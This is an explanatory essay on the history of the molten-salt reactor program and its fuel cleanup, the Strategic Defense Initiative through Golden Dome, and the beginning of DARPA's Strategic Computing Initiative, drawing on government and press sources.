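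People still disagree about how well the reactor ran. Ramana counts 225 shutdowns, only 58 of them planned, and says the reactor operated for 13,172 hours, or around 40 percent of the time. But the US Atomic Energy Commission's *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor* (1972) shows that 13,172 is the number of equivalent full-power hours. The reactor was critical for 17,655 hours, about 44 percent of the time between its first start and its last shutdown. That is poor for a power station but reasonable for an experiment whose staff stopped it for months to change the fuel. The Commission, which had little enthusiasm for the concept, wrote that the experiment had achieved all its objectives, though these were modest and far short of what a commercial plant would require.

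The reactor also exposed three problems. Its pipes were made of Hastelloy N, a nickel alloy that Oak Ridge had developed for hot salt. Neutrons made the alloy brittle, and tellurium, a fission product, caused tiny cracks in it. The lithium in the salt also produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that leaks through hot metal. MacPherson says that Oak Ridge later found remedies for all three, including a modified alloy and a small adjustment to the salt's chemistry that controlled the cracking. Nobody has tried them together in a running reactor of commercial size.

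### The breeder that Oak Ridge wanted to build

From 1960 the program's funding depended on whether a salt reactor could breed. When thorium absorbs a neutron, it turns first into protactinium-233 and then, with a half-life of 27 days, into uranium-233. If the protactinium absorbs another neutron first, the new fuel is lost. So Oak Ridge planned to draw off a stream of salt continuously, remove the protactinium and some of the fission products, and return the rest. All the salt would pass through a chemical plant every ten days.

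The processes for this plant existed only at laboratory scale. Even with the plant, the reactor would have made about 106 atoms of new fuel for every 100 it used and taken 22 years to double its stock of fuel. The graphite would have lasted about four years.

By 1972 the government had spent about $150 million on molten-salt technology, $70 million of it on civilian power. If the other $80 million all went to the aircraft program, it made up about 8 percent of that program's total cost. The molten-salt breeder was receiving $5 million a year. Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over eleven years to build a demonstration reactor, while spending on the sodium-cooled breeder, which the Commission preferred, was heading for $400 million a year. The Commission refused and in January 1973 ordered the laboratory to stop work. It reinstated the work a year later, for reasons MacPherson never understood.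 The government then rejected a second plan, for $720 million, and ended the program in 1976 "for budgetary reasons".

In its 1972 evaluation, the Commission gave mostly technical reasons: unproven metals, tritium, large components that nobody had built, and maintenance on equipment full of fission products. It estimated that a commercial reactor could take up to $2 billion of government money, and it wanted a firm commitment from the power industry first. That condition was partly circular, since the Commission also said that industry was holding back because of its existing commitments to other reactors.

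MacPherson blamed politics, arguing that only people in Oak Ridge really understood the technology, while the sodium breeder had contracts all over the country. He also noted that the evaluation came before the remedies for tritium and cracking, and he did not believe the government had ever reassessed the reactor. Ramana thinks this explanation ignores the technical problems, and cites a 1975 congressional study that listed, among the arguments for stopping, that the reactor might never work and that nobody was likely to need it.

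Both sides have a point, but competition for funds seems the most likely main cause. The Commission wanted a breeder, and without the sodium design it would probably have spent more on the salt one. The salt design had problems, but they didn't justify ending research that cost $5 million a year. Still, more money might only have delayed the end, because growth in electricity demand slowed and uranium stayed plentiful. By 1985 even MacPherson thought breeders were unlikely to be needed before 2035.

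### Fuel left in the tanks

The program left 36 periodic reports, many technical papers, the Hastelloy alloy, the reactor itself and a small group of engineers who still believed in the idea. In 1969 the operators drained the fuel salt into two underground tanks, where it froze. They did not strip out the uranium because they thought they might restart the reactor, according to Energy from Thorium's *1997 DOE MSRE Disposition Study* (2006), a post by an advocate of the technology who had talked to Oak Ridge veterans.

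Radiation slowly knocked fluorine gas out of the solid salt. To make the fluorine recombine and keep the fuel stable, the staff warmed the salt for two weeks every year. Del Cul, a chemist at the laboratory, reports that later experiments showed the heating also turned some of the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas when fluorine was present. This gas carried uranium out of the tanks.

Meanwhile people were using the building as offices and laboratories. In March 1994 a gas sample from the pipes contained up to 8 percent uranium hexafluoride, where the surveyors had expected parts per million. Two to three kilograms of uranium had collected in a charcoal filter surrounded by water, which could have helped start a chain reaction. Managers evacuated the building. The cleanup team brought in chemists, uranium hexafluoride experts from a nearby enrichment plant, and two retired engineers from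 the original experiment, according to *Ending the MSRE*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory newsletter article written about four years later. Mac Toth, one of the chemists, said a hasty start could have caused an explosion. "The key was having people with a molten-salt background still around," he added.

Workers made the filter safe by 2001 and removed most of the uranium from the fuel salt by 2008. The salt and its fission products are still in the tanks. Cleanup officials told Oak Ridge Today (2017) that the dose rate in the most radioactive area was about 1,000 rem per hour (an average American receives 0.62 rem in a year).

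Cagle and Pugh's 1977 *Decommissioning Study for the ORNL Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE)* put the cost of dismantling all the process equipment at $11.6 million, or very roughly $47 million in 2017 prices. By 2017 the Department of Energy expected to pay $150 million to $200 million just to remove and dispose of the salt, and was considering filling the vault with concrete instead. Ramana puts the spending up to 2022 in the hundreds of millions, plus about $10 million a year for upkeep. The upkeep figure may include neighboring facilities, since the $12 million budget request that officials described in 2017 also covered other waste operations at the laboratory.

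The Department of Energy says the tanks still produce small amounts of uranium hexafluoride. In 2024 it finished installing a system to ventilate them continuously. By mid-2026 the cleanup contractor, UCOR, had completed the startup reviews and was about to switch to the new system (UCOR, 2026). The building will then stand until its demolition, which has no announced date.

### The revival, and what it had to make again

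The new American projects differ in how much they borrow from the 1960s design. Natura Resources' 1-megawatt reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas is the closest to the original and will run on liquid fluoride fuel. The Department of Energy approved its safety design agreement in July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Molten salt reactor gets US safety design approval*, 2026). Kairos Power uses solid fuel and takes only the salt coolant from the original. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, a project of the utility Southern Company, Idaho National Laboratory and the shipping-reactor company Core Power, uses chloride salts and fast neutrons. The government is sharing the cost, and the target for first criticality is 2027 (World Nuclear News, *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development*, 2026).

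Brookings' *Leslie and Mark's Old/New Idea* describes how two engineers took up salt reactors after finding a 50-year-old Oak Ridge paper in a library. In *What does it take to build a domestic fuel salt supply chain?*, Burak (2026) notes that some developers are following the MSRE's fuel recipe, but that the United States needs new facilities to turn uranium and thorium into salts.

The coolant is the clearest case of a lost supplier. It is a mixture of lithium and beryllium fluorides, and its lithium must be almost pure lithium-7 because the other natural isotope absorbs too many neutrons. Although the recipe was public, nobody was selling the salt. In *Producing a 1960s Molten Salt Coolant for 21st Century Reactors*, Kairos Power describes developing its own lithium enrichment process and a salt plant in Albuquerque. Natura got the original salt instead. *Department of Energy Provides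 Rare Salt Material to Natura Resources* (2026) reports that more than 4,700 pounds of it, which Oak Ridge had stored since 1969, reached Texas that September. Enlit World calls this salt essential for Natura's reactor to reach criticality.

Oak Ridge has also had to rebuild some of its equipment and data. In 2016 its researchers were running the country's first pumped loop for hot fluoride salt since the 1970s. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL completes challenging molten salt property measurements*, the laboratory has been measuring the properties of fuel salts for a database that developers use in their simulations. The choice of metals is also unsettled. Ramana cites a 2018 review at Idaho National Laboratory that could only recommend a systematic program to develop them.

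Not every difficulty comes from lost skill. The old program had never made chloride fuel, so better records from Oak Ridge would have helped the Idaho team little. The team started making the fuel in 2020 and fell far short of its target of converting 90 percent of the uranium metal into salt. It took until 2024 to find the step that eventually raised conversion to 95 percent. The reactor needs 72 to 75 batches of 18 kilograms each, and a batch that used to take more than a week now takes as little as a day.

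In 1985 MacPherson wrote that the knowledge, "as preserved on paper, is available to any group" that wanted to start again. The papers were available, and they were good enough to bring new people into the field decades later, but they were not enough to get a reactor built. The closest test is Natura, which needed a stock of the old salt and help from the national laboratories as well as the reports.

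There is less evidence about hands-on skill, and most of it comes from the 1994 emergency. Nobody in 1969 understood what the yearly heating would do, so the old reports could not have included a warning about it. The laboratory coped because it could still call people who had run the reactor. An engineer who was 30 when the MSRE shut down would be about 87 in 2026.

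## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the agency that succeeded it

The molten-salt program lost its funding while its engineers still believed in the goal. By contrast, the government gave up the Strategic Defense Initiative's original goal within ten years, but the organization it had created to pursue that goal now has a larger budget, after inflation, than it ever had in the 1980s.

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Until then the United States had relied on deterrence, the idea that the Soviet Union would not attack because the Americans could strike back. Critics called Reagan's idea Star Wars, and the name stuck. In April 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization. It took over most of the Army's advanced missile defense research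 and much of DARPA's work on lasers and particle beams, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review of the program's first ten years.

The United States had already tried missile defense once. In July 1962 an Army Zeus missile, fired from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, came close enough to a warhead launched from California to have destroyed it. In 1967 the Johnson administration planned 17 sites to protect cities against a Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. Nixon changed the purpose to protecting missile silos, and a treaty with the Soviet Union soon limited each country to two sites, and later to one. The American site, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975. The Pentagon shut it down four months later, because the Soviets now had missiles with several warheads each and the site no longer seemed worth its cost.

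### Four chances to hit a missile

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. The designers of the Strategic Defense Initiative wanted to attack it at every stage of the flight.

1. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket's engines are burning. The missile is bright and easy to find, and one hit destroys all its warheads. But the interceptor has to be close by already, which in practice means in orbit.
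2. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle releases the warheads and decoys one after another over several minutes.
3. In midcourse, the warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. This leaves plenty of time to shoot, but in a vacuum a balloon flies exactly like a heavy warhead, so the defense has to tell them apart.
4. In the terminal phase, the air strips away the light decoys. Only a minute or so remains, and each interceptor can protect only a small area.

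Layered defenses are appealing because the fractions of warheads that get through each layer multiply. Soviet missiles carried nearly 10,000 warheads in the late 1980s. If each of four layers stopped 80 percent of the warheads that reached it, the fraction getting through all four would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, which is about 16 warheads. If each layer stopped 50 percent, about 625 would get through.

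Sixteen warheads could still kill millions of people, so even the optimistic case would not make missiles obsolete. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, but if they share sensors or software, a single fault could weaken all of them. The boost layer matters far more than the others, because a missile that survives it can release ten warheads and dozens of decoys for the other layers to sort out. A full shield therefore needed weapons in space, which were the most expensive part of the plan and the part the treaty most clearly restricted.

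### From a full shield to battlefield defense

The original plan was to do research until the early 1990s and then let a future president and Congress decide whether to build anything. Weinberger and his advisers first scaled back the plan in late 1986, when they designed a "Phase I" that used rocket-powered interceptors on satellites and on the ground and left lasers for later. Phase I was meant to disrupt a Soviet first strike and to stop small or accidental attacks. It would have strengthened deterrence, which Reagan had talked about replacing.

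Weinberger moved Phase I into the Pentagon's formal purchasing process in September 1987. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had warned him that the design was at an early stage and that nobody had worked out how to protect the satellites or tell warheads from decoys. The official cost estimate was $145.7 billion in June 1987, very roughly $360 billion in 2026 prices. It fell to $115.4 billion a year later, $69.1 billion in September 1988 and $55.3 billion in November 1989. GAO attributes the drop to redesign, smaller quantities, lower support costs and changes in the cost-estimating models, which don't by themselves lower the actual cost.

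The most important redesign was Brilliant Pebbles, which replaced the first plan in 1990. That plan had grouped interceptors in large "garage" satellites, which were expensive and easy to attack. Brilliant Pebbles would have put thousands of small interceptors into orbit separately, each with its own sensors and enough computing power to operate on its own.

In January 1991 President Bush cut the goal again, to protection against accidental launches and limited attacks from anywhere in the world. The threat was smaller, but the new plan promised nearly perfect protection, which strained the design in new ways. Congress added its own priorities in the Missile Defense Act of December 1991, which called for early deployment of a first site in the United States and of "theater" defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The act kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the first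 deployment. Theater defense was easy to justify because Iraq had fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia early that year.

In May 1993, Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, made theater defense the top priority and renamed the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. He described the changes as "a shift away from a crash program" for space-based defenses against a threat that had receded.

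The collapse of the Soviet Union explains the later reductions but not the first, which came when the Soviet arsenal was near its peak. In spring 1988 a Defense Science Board group was already suggesting a first deployment of only 100 interceptors. Had the Soviet Union survived, Congress might have paid for some version of Phase I, but probably not for the shield proposed in 1983. That goal failed because of engineering problems and cost, and the partial shield that replaced it lost most of its purpose when the Cold War ended.

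### What $30.4 billion bought

By the end of fiscal 1993 the program had spent $30.4 billion, including $1.7 billion at the Department of Energy. GAO's breakdown covers some of the larger projects.

| Project | Spending, 1985 to 1993 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and aiming for beam weapons | $1,584 million | The organization cancelled the main experiment, Starlab, after spending $600 million on it |
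| Free electron laser | $1,244 million | Shrank to basic research after the construction of a $72.4 million facility |
| Brilliant Pebbles | $1,243 million | Became a small research program in 1993 and ended soon after |
| Space-based chemical laser | $873 million | No weapon |
| Neutral particle beam | $840 million | No weapon |
| Interceptor for use inside the atmosphere | $721 million | A new design replaced it, and work on that stopped in 1992 |
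| Space-based interceptor in a "garage" | $684 million | Brilliant Pebbles replaced it |
| Two missile-tracking systems | $625 million | A cheaper satellite design replaced both |
| Theater defense interceptors | $981 million | Led to weapons now in service |
| Ground-launched interceptor for use in space | $979 million | Led to the interceptors now in Alaska and California |
| Ground-based radar | $565 million | Led to radars now in service |

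The projects in the first eight rows cost about $7.8 billion, a quarter of the total, and produced nothing that entered service. The last three, which led most directly to working weapons, cost about $2.5 billion, or 8 percent. Most of the remaining money went to general research, data gathering, studies and management. Nobody can say how much of that work helped the weapons that survived, though some of it certainly contributed to the infrared sensors on today's interceptors.

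GAO blamed much of the waste on optimistic planning. Between 1985 and 1993, Congress gave the program an average of 29 percent less than it requested. Managers kept starting projects as if they would get the full amount, then had to cancel some of them after large investments.

Most of the surviving hardware is for smaller jobs than the one Reagan described. The Army's PAC-3 interceptor, which destroys a missile by hitting it, saw combat in Iraq in 2003. The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system, or THAAD, covers a wider area and reached its first Army unit in 2008, seven years later than planned. The Navy's SM-3 interceptor carries a descendant of a small homing projectile that the initiative funded. The 44 Ground-Based Interceptors in silos in Alaska and California are meant to defend the United States itself, mainly against North Korea.

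The facilities have lasted too. Kwajalein predates the initiative, but missile defense has kept it in use, and the Army has named the test site after Reagan. The initiative built a center near Colorado Springs to simulate missile battles, and its successor still uses the complex to run exercises and integrate the missile defense system. Huntsville, Alabama, home of the Army's missile engineers since the 1950s, is now the successor agency's largest base. Lockheed, Boeing and Raytheon, which all worked on the initiative, still build the main systems.

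Michael Griffin, who ran the initiative's technology work in the late 1980s, also carried its ideas forward. He later headed NASA and became the Pentagon's research chief in 2018. In that job, he pushed for new satellites to track missiles and argued that space-based interceptors were affordable.

The commercial benefits were modest. By the end of 1993, the organization counted 97 products on the market that had come out of its research, including secure computers and software for cooling computer chips. It also left a lighter cleanup burden than the reactor programs did. The nuclear explosions for its X-ray laser research took place underground in Nevada, at a site that earlier weapons tests had contaminated.

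### The budget in constant dollars

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists the agency's yearly appropriations under all three of its names. The table below converts selected years to 2020 dollars with the GDP deflator, the broadest official measure of price changes, so the last two columns are approximate. The 1984 baseline is the roughly $1 billion that the Pentagon was already spending on the projects the initiative absorbed. Figures for recent years come from *MDA and the Color of Money*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, and Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency’s FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025).

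| Fiscal year | Budget at the time | In 2020 dollars | Share of 1990 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 (before the initiative had a budget) | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion | 30% |
| 1985 | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion | 41% |
| 1990 (peak of the initiative) | $4.0 billion | $7.1 billion | 100% |
| 1995 | $2.8 billion | $4.4 billion | 62% |
| 2001 | $4.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 96% |
| 2002 | $7.8 billion | $10.9 billion | 153% |
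| 2007 | $9.4 billion | $11.5 billion | 162% |
| 2013 | $7.7 billion | $8.6 billion | 120% |
| 2025 | $10.4 billion | $8.5 billion | 119% |
| 2026 (request, with one-time money) | $13.2 billion | $10.5 billion | 147% |

Two years after Aspin declared the Star Wars era over, missile defense still had 62 percent of its peak budget, whereas the nuclear aircraft program had kept about 13 percent one year after its cancellation. Even at its low point, the successor organization had about twice as much as missile defense had received in 1984. Measured the same way, spending from 1985 to 1999 totals about $60 billion in fiscal 2001 dollars, close to the commonly quoted $61 billion.

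The share retained depends on which programs count as the successor. If only space-based weapons count, the core of the 1983 plan, the share in the mid-1990s was close to zero apart from some laser research. If every Pentagon missile defense program counts, it would be much higher, since the Army, Navy and Space Force also spend heavily on missile defense. *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021* (von Hippel, 2021) puts total spending at $377 billion in 2020 dollars, including the programs of the 1960s and 1970s and, from 2016, some of the other services' spending.

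Congress drove the budget's recovery. It gave the program less than the president requested through the 1980s, but more than he requested after Republicans won Congress in 1994. For fiscal 1998 the Clinton administration asked for $2.6 billion and Congress appropriated $3.8 billion. In the summer of 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that hostile countries could build long-range missiles with little notice, and a few weeks later North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. By then the organization had changed its goal from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping a few missiles from a poor country. This was mission substitution, although the new threat was real and the organization's existing skills suited it well.

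### What the physicists and programmers objected to

A 1987 study of beam weapons by the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists, is a technical criticism still worth reading. The panel had access to classified data and included specialists in lasers and particle beams. It compared what existing devices could do with what was needed to destroy a missile from a great distance. Chemical lasers, among the most mature candidates, needed at least a hundred times more power at acceptable beam quality, and some other lasers were further off. The panel estimated that, even under the best conditions, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether the weapons were feasible.

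Supporters correctly replied that the physicists' study covered only beam weapons and ignored rocket interceptors. By then the Pentagon had also switched Phase I to rockets and postponed the beams that the physicists were criticizing. But there was no credible route to the full shield without beams, and nearly forty years later nobody has deployed a beam weapon that can destroy a long-range missile.

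The other criticism came from inside the program. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft, resigned from a panel advising the initiative on its battle-management computers, the machines that would assign weapons to targets. (DARPA was paying for related research under its Strategic Computing Initiative.) Parnas sent the Pentagon eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever be able to trust the software. His argument went roughly like this:

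- A bridge that holds ten tons and twenty tons will hold fifteen. Software has no such continuity. It can work with one set of inputs and fail with a nearly identical one, so a limited number of tests proves little.
- Large programs become reliable through use. People run them, find the errors and fix them. The first realistic use of this system would be a nuclear war that lasted half an hour.
- Programmers need to know what the software must do. Here the enemy would choose the decoys and tactics, and could change them at any time.

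Parnas asked for good reason to believe that the system would not fail catastrophically the first time it was used, not for perfection. Without that confidence, he argued, the United States would have to keep its own missiles, and the Soviets would build more of theirs because they had to assume the shield might work.

The rest of the panel disagreed. In its December 1985 report, it said the software was feasible if the designers organized the whole defense around it. It criticized the contractors for treating the software as an afterthought to the weapons. It recommended loosely connected groups of satellites that could fight on their own, so that an error in one group would not spread and engineers could test each group separately. Brilliant Pebbles fits this advice well. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, told Congress he saw no reason engineers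 could not build the software with existing methods.

The panel's answer deals with failures that spread, but not with a mistake in the program itself, which would exist in all of the thousands of identical satellites running it. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas. It judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

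The United States never built the full missile defense system, so the argument over whether it would have worked cannot be settled directly. The failure of a much smaller system offers some evidence. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and because one tenth has no exact value in binary, each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Army programmers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

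Parnas had described a very similar failure. The error didn't show up in the tests, people found it by using the system, and the repair came too late for one battle. The Patriot has since become a good weapon because it went through many battles. That also supports Parnas's case, since a shield against a massive nuclear attack would go through only one.

### The treaty that stood in the way

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the number of missile defense sites and banned the development, testing and deployment of defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles. It was a safety norm in the sense that it was meant to keep a country with a good shield from feeling safe enough to attack first, and to keep each side from answering the other's shield with more missiles.

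For thirteen years American officials read the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as banning tests of space-based defenses outside the laboratory. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, worked out by the State Department's lawyer, Abraham Sofaer. It held that the ban covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, so the United States could develop and test lasers in space as long as it didn't deploy them. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the older reading. Congress then refused to pay for tests that would violate that reading. The administration never gave up its claim but kept to the older reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

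The rule therefore survived the program whose backers most wanted to get rid of it, largely because Congress controlled the money. The next serious attempt to end it succeeded when President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. The budget had started to rise before that. Bush requested $8.3 billion for fiscal 2002, compared with $4.5 billion requested the year before. His administration had already decided to build a defense that the treaty restricted.

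CSIS's researchers argue that the United States could put a limited defense in place by 2004 only because of the long period of research under the treaty. That seems right. It also means that a crash program that failed in the 1980s helped end the treaty fifteen years after the program's goal had shrunk, because it kept in place an organization that was ready to build as soon as a president asked.

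### Did it help end the Cold War?

Many of Reagan's supporters think the initiative was worth the money regardless of what it built. They argue that Soviet leaders feared they couldn't match it, and that this fear brought them back to arms talks, strained their economy and hastened the end of the Soviet Union. The White House was already calling the program "a main inducement" for the Soviets to negotiate deep cuts, and there is good evidence that it worried them. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered enormous reductions in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine the initiative to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

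The same summit is also the best evidence that the initiative hindered arms control. The initiative may have brought Gorbachev to the table, but it also kept him and Reagan from signing anything. Progress came after February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on the initiative as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, had been telling audiences in Moscow that the Soviets could defeat such a shield cheaply and needn't worry about it.

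Evidence that SDI strained the Soviet economy is harder to find. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has studied Soviet documents from the period, concluded that the program did not cause a large increase in Soviet military spending. Soviet design bureaus used it to win approval for projects they already wanted, and the leadership settled on countermeasures that cost much less than a missile shield. The Soviet economy had many other problems, including a collapse in oil prices in 1986.

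The initiative probably had some effect on Soviet diplomacy and little on Soviet finances. Historians have found little evidence that the Soviet Union spent more in response, which weakens the claim that the initiative bankrupted it. Russia did keep some of the countermeasures. Its Avangard weapon grew out of a 1987 project for a warhead that glides and maneuvers to avoid interceptors. Vladimir Putin presented Avangard in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States now wants to build a defense against such weapons.

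### Freedom from the ordinary rules

In January 2002 Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, renamed the organization the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from most of the rules for buying weapons. Normally a military service drafts the requirements for a weapon, and a council of senior officers approves them. The program then sets a baseline for cost, schedule and performance and must pass a review before each stage. Independent testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions before full production. The new agency could set its own targets, put early versions into service and improve them later. The usual process would apply only when it transferred a system to the Army, Navy or Air Force.

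The Missile Defense Agency was exempted from the normal rules so that it could move quickly. In December 2002 President Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004, and the agency met that deadline, which it probably couldn't have done without the exemption. But in the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave its silo. Since 1999 the interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of the tests, and the crews usually knew a good deal about the target in advance.

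Congress's auditors have repeatedly criticized these arrangements. Without baselines, they could not tell whether the agency was meeting its cost and schedule goals. They also objected to the agency buying hardware before testing it. In 2010 a new version of the part that hits the warhead failed both its tests, after the agency had already begun installing it. Finding the fault, fixing it and proving the fix raised the cost of demonstrating the part from $236 million to more than $1 billion, and the first successful intercept came in June 2014. The Pentagon cancelled a planned replacement in 2019, after spending about $1.2 billion on it.

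The exemptions also affected the budget. From 2004 to 2008 the agency could pay for almost everything out of research money, including building silos and buying interceptors. According to CSIS, a 2008 law ended that. Research fell from 96.7 percent of the budget in 2007 to 67.4 percent in 2014, partly because spending was relabeled and partly because the agency was now running the weapons it had built. The military services were originally supposed to take over those weapons. The Army did take over the PAC-3 interceptor, but the agency kept paying for most of the rest, since any service that took over a system would also have to find money for it. The agency was set up for research but had become a buyer and operator of weapons, and such organizations are hard to close.

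Congress and the Pentagon have since restored some oversight. The law now requires baselines, and in 2020 the Pentagon added outside reviews for some decisions. But the exemptions were largely in place two decades after the emergency that justified them.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a defense of the whole country, including interceptors in space, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". He soon named it Golden Dome, appointed Space Force General Michael Guetlein to lead it, and said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The stated goal is broader than Reagan's, which covered only ballistic missiles.

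Guetlein has since put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, puts a system that broadly meets the order at about $1.2 trillion over twenty years, in 2026 dollars, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The two figures are for different systems. The Pentagon had not published its design and refused to brief CBO, so CBO's analysts had to devise a system with four layers of interceptors from the wording of the order.

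The space layer accounts for most of the difference. CBO's system has 7,800 interceptors in orbit at an average of $22 million each, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. They would last five years, so the government would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year. Over twenty years it would buy more than 30,000, and the space layer takes $743 billion of the total. The system needs so many because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes, and at any given moment nearly all of them are over the wrong place. The designers of Brilliant Pebbles had the same problem in 1990, though launches and satellites have become much cheaper since then.

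The office told Defense One (2026) that even its $1.2 trillion system "would not be impenetrable", particularly against a large attack by a major power. Guetlein has conceded that space-based interceptors may cost too much to build.

In September 2026 he explained what the program would do first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or a strike by a "rogue nation". A second stage, with new technology such as beam weapons, is due by 2035. The first stage is close to the goal Bush set in 1991. The government took nearly eight years to scale back Reagan's program from a full shield to protection against limited attacks, and about twenty months to set a similar goal for Golden Dome's first stage.

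The space interceptors are still being developed through a prize competition. In August 2026, twelve companies passed the first of four rounds, which tested components on the ground. Flight tests start in 2027, and each team that puts an interceptor where the Space Force asks will get $126 million. The prizes total $3.2 billion, and large production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judged the weapons feasible.

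Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025 through a one-time budget law. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in regular funds and $17.1 billion through another one-time law, which the Senate's Republican leader said in September was unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators criticized this approach and offered another $9.4 billion in regular money instead. Together with the regular request, that is a little over half of what the Pentagon wanted. They also asked for an independent cost estimate and refused to create a separate Golden Dome fund. Keeping the money in the ordinary missile defense accounts could allow the funding to continue even if the Golden Dome name is dropped.

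In August Guetlein warned that the program would be in danger if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it. But in November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that the 2026 money was all under contract and that the temporary budget then in force was not a concern, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026). The article also reports that the White House was then asking Congress to let it spend $5 billion more on Golden Dome under that budget. Holmes also said that the command and control software had passed its tests "with flying colors". The Pentagon has released few details, so outsiders can't yet tell how closely the tests resembled an attack.

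## The Strategic Computing Initiative and what it left to computer science

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an unsuccessful attempt to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason. The initiative was separate from the Star Wars missile defense program, which kept its own agency. Many people confused the two because both began in 1983 under similar names, and DARPA's director claimed to have named them both. By 1990, DARPA had quietly dropped the goal of machine intelligence and was putting its effort into faster computers for scientists.

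The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the history, argued with Roland and Shiman about who would control its conclusions, and stopped paying for it before they had finished. They saw more of the agency's records than other outsiders could, and by the end they had little reason to flatter it.

### A pyramid and a timeline

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. He thought three fields were ready for rapid progress: computer chips, AI software, and parallel computers, which use many processors on one problem at once. He also thought the lean budgets of the 1970s had left universities with too little money for all their good researchers. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year program costing $648 million to $730 million, on top of what his office already spent.

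Kahn pictured the program as a pyramid. At the bottom were shared services such as networks and chip-making. Better chips would go into parallel computers, which would run the AI software. The software would recognize images, speech and ordinary language, and would include expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. (A naval one might contain the rule "if a ship's boiler is under repair, do not assign the ship to a patrol".) Military uses would be at the top. Each layer needed the one below it, and DARPA would try to develop them all at once.

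Robert Cooper, DARPA's director and an engineer who had run a NASA center, liked the idea but didn't think he could sell a "technology base" to Congress. He wanted specific products with dates. Kahn replied that nobody can schedule discoveries, and compared the demand to asking Lewis and Clark, before they set out, to describe what they would find. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer recently hired from Xerox, lead a rewrite of the plan. The version of 28 October 1983 kept Kahn's pyramid, but three military applications were now supposed to drive the research, and timelines ran to 1993.

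Roland and Shiman think the two approaches were incompatible, and the schedule supports their view. Work on the applications started at about the same time as the research they depended on. The applications' designers could either use existing parts, which would not advance the research, or plan around parts that nobody had invented yet.

The initiative seemed urgent because Japan's government had announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for AI, in the fall of 1981. Cooper didn't consider the project a major threat, because he thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation and had chosen a poor technical route, but he could see that it would help him get money. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, co-wrote a 1983 book warning that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in America, and he repeated the warning to Congress.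 In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee scolded Cooper for seeming indifferent to the Japanese. Cooper easily got the initial $50 million he requested.

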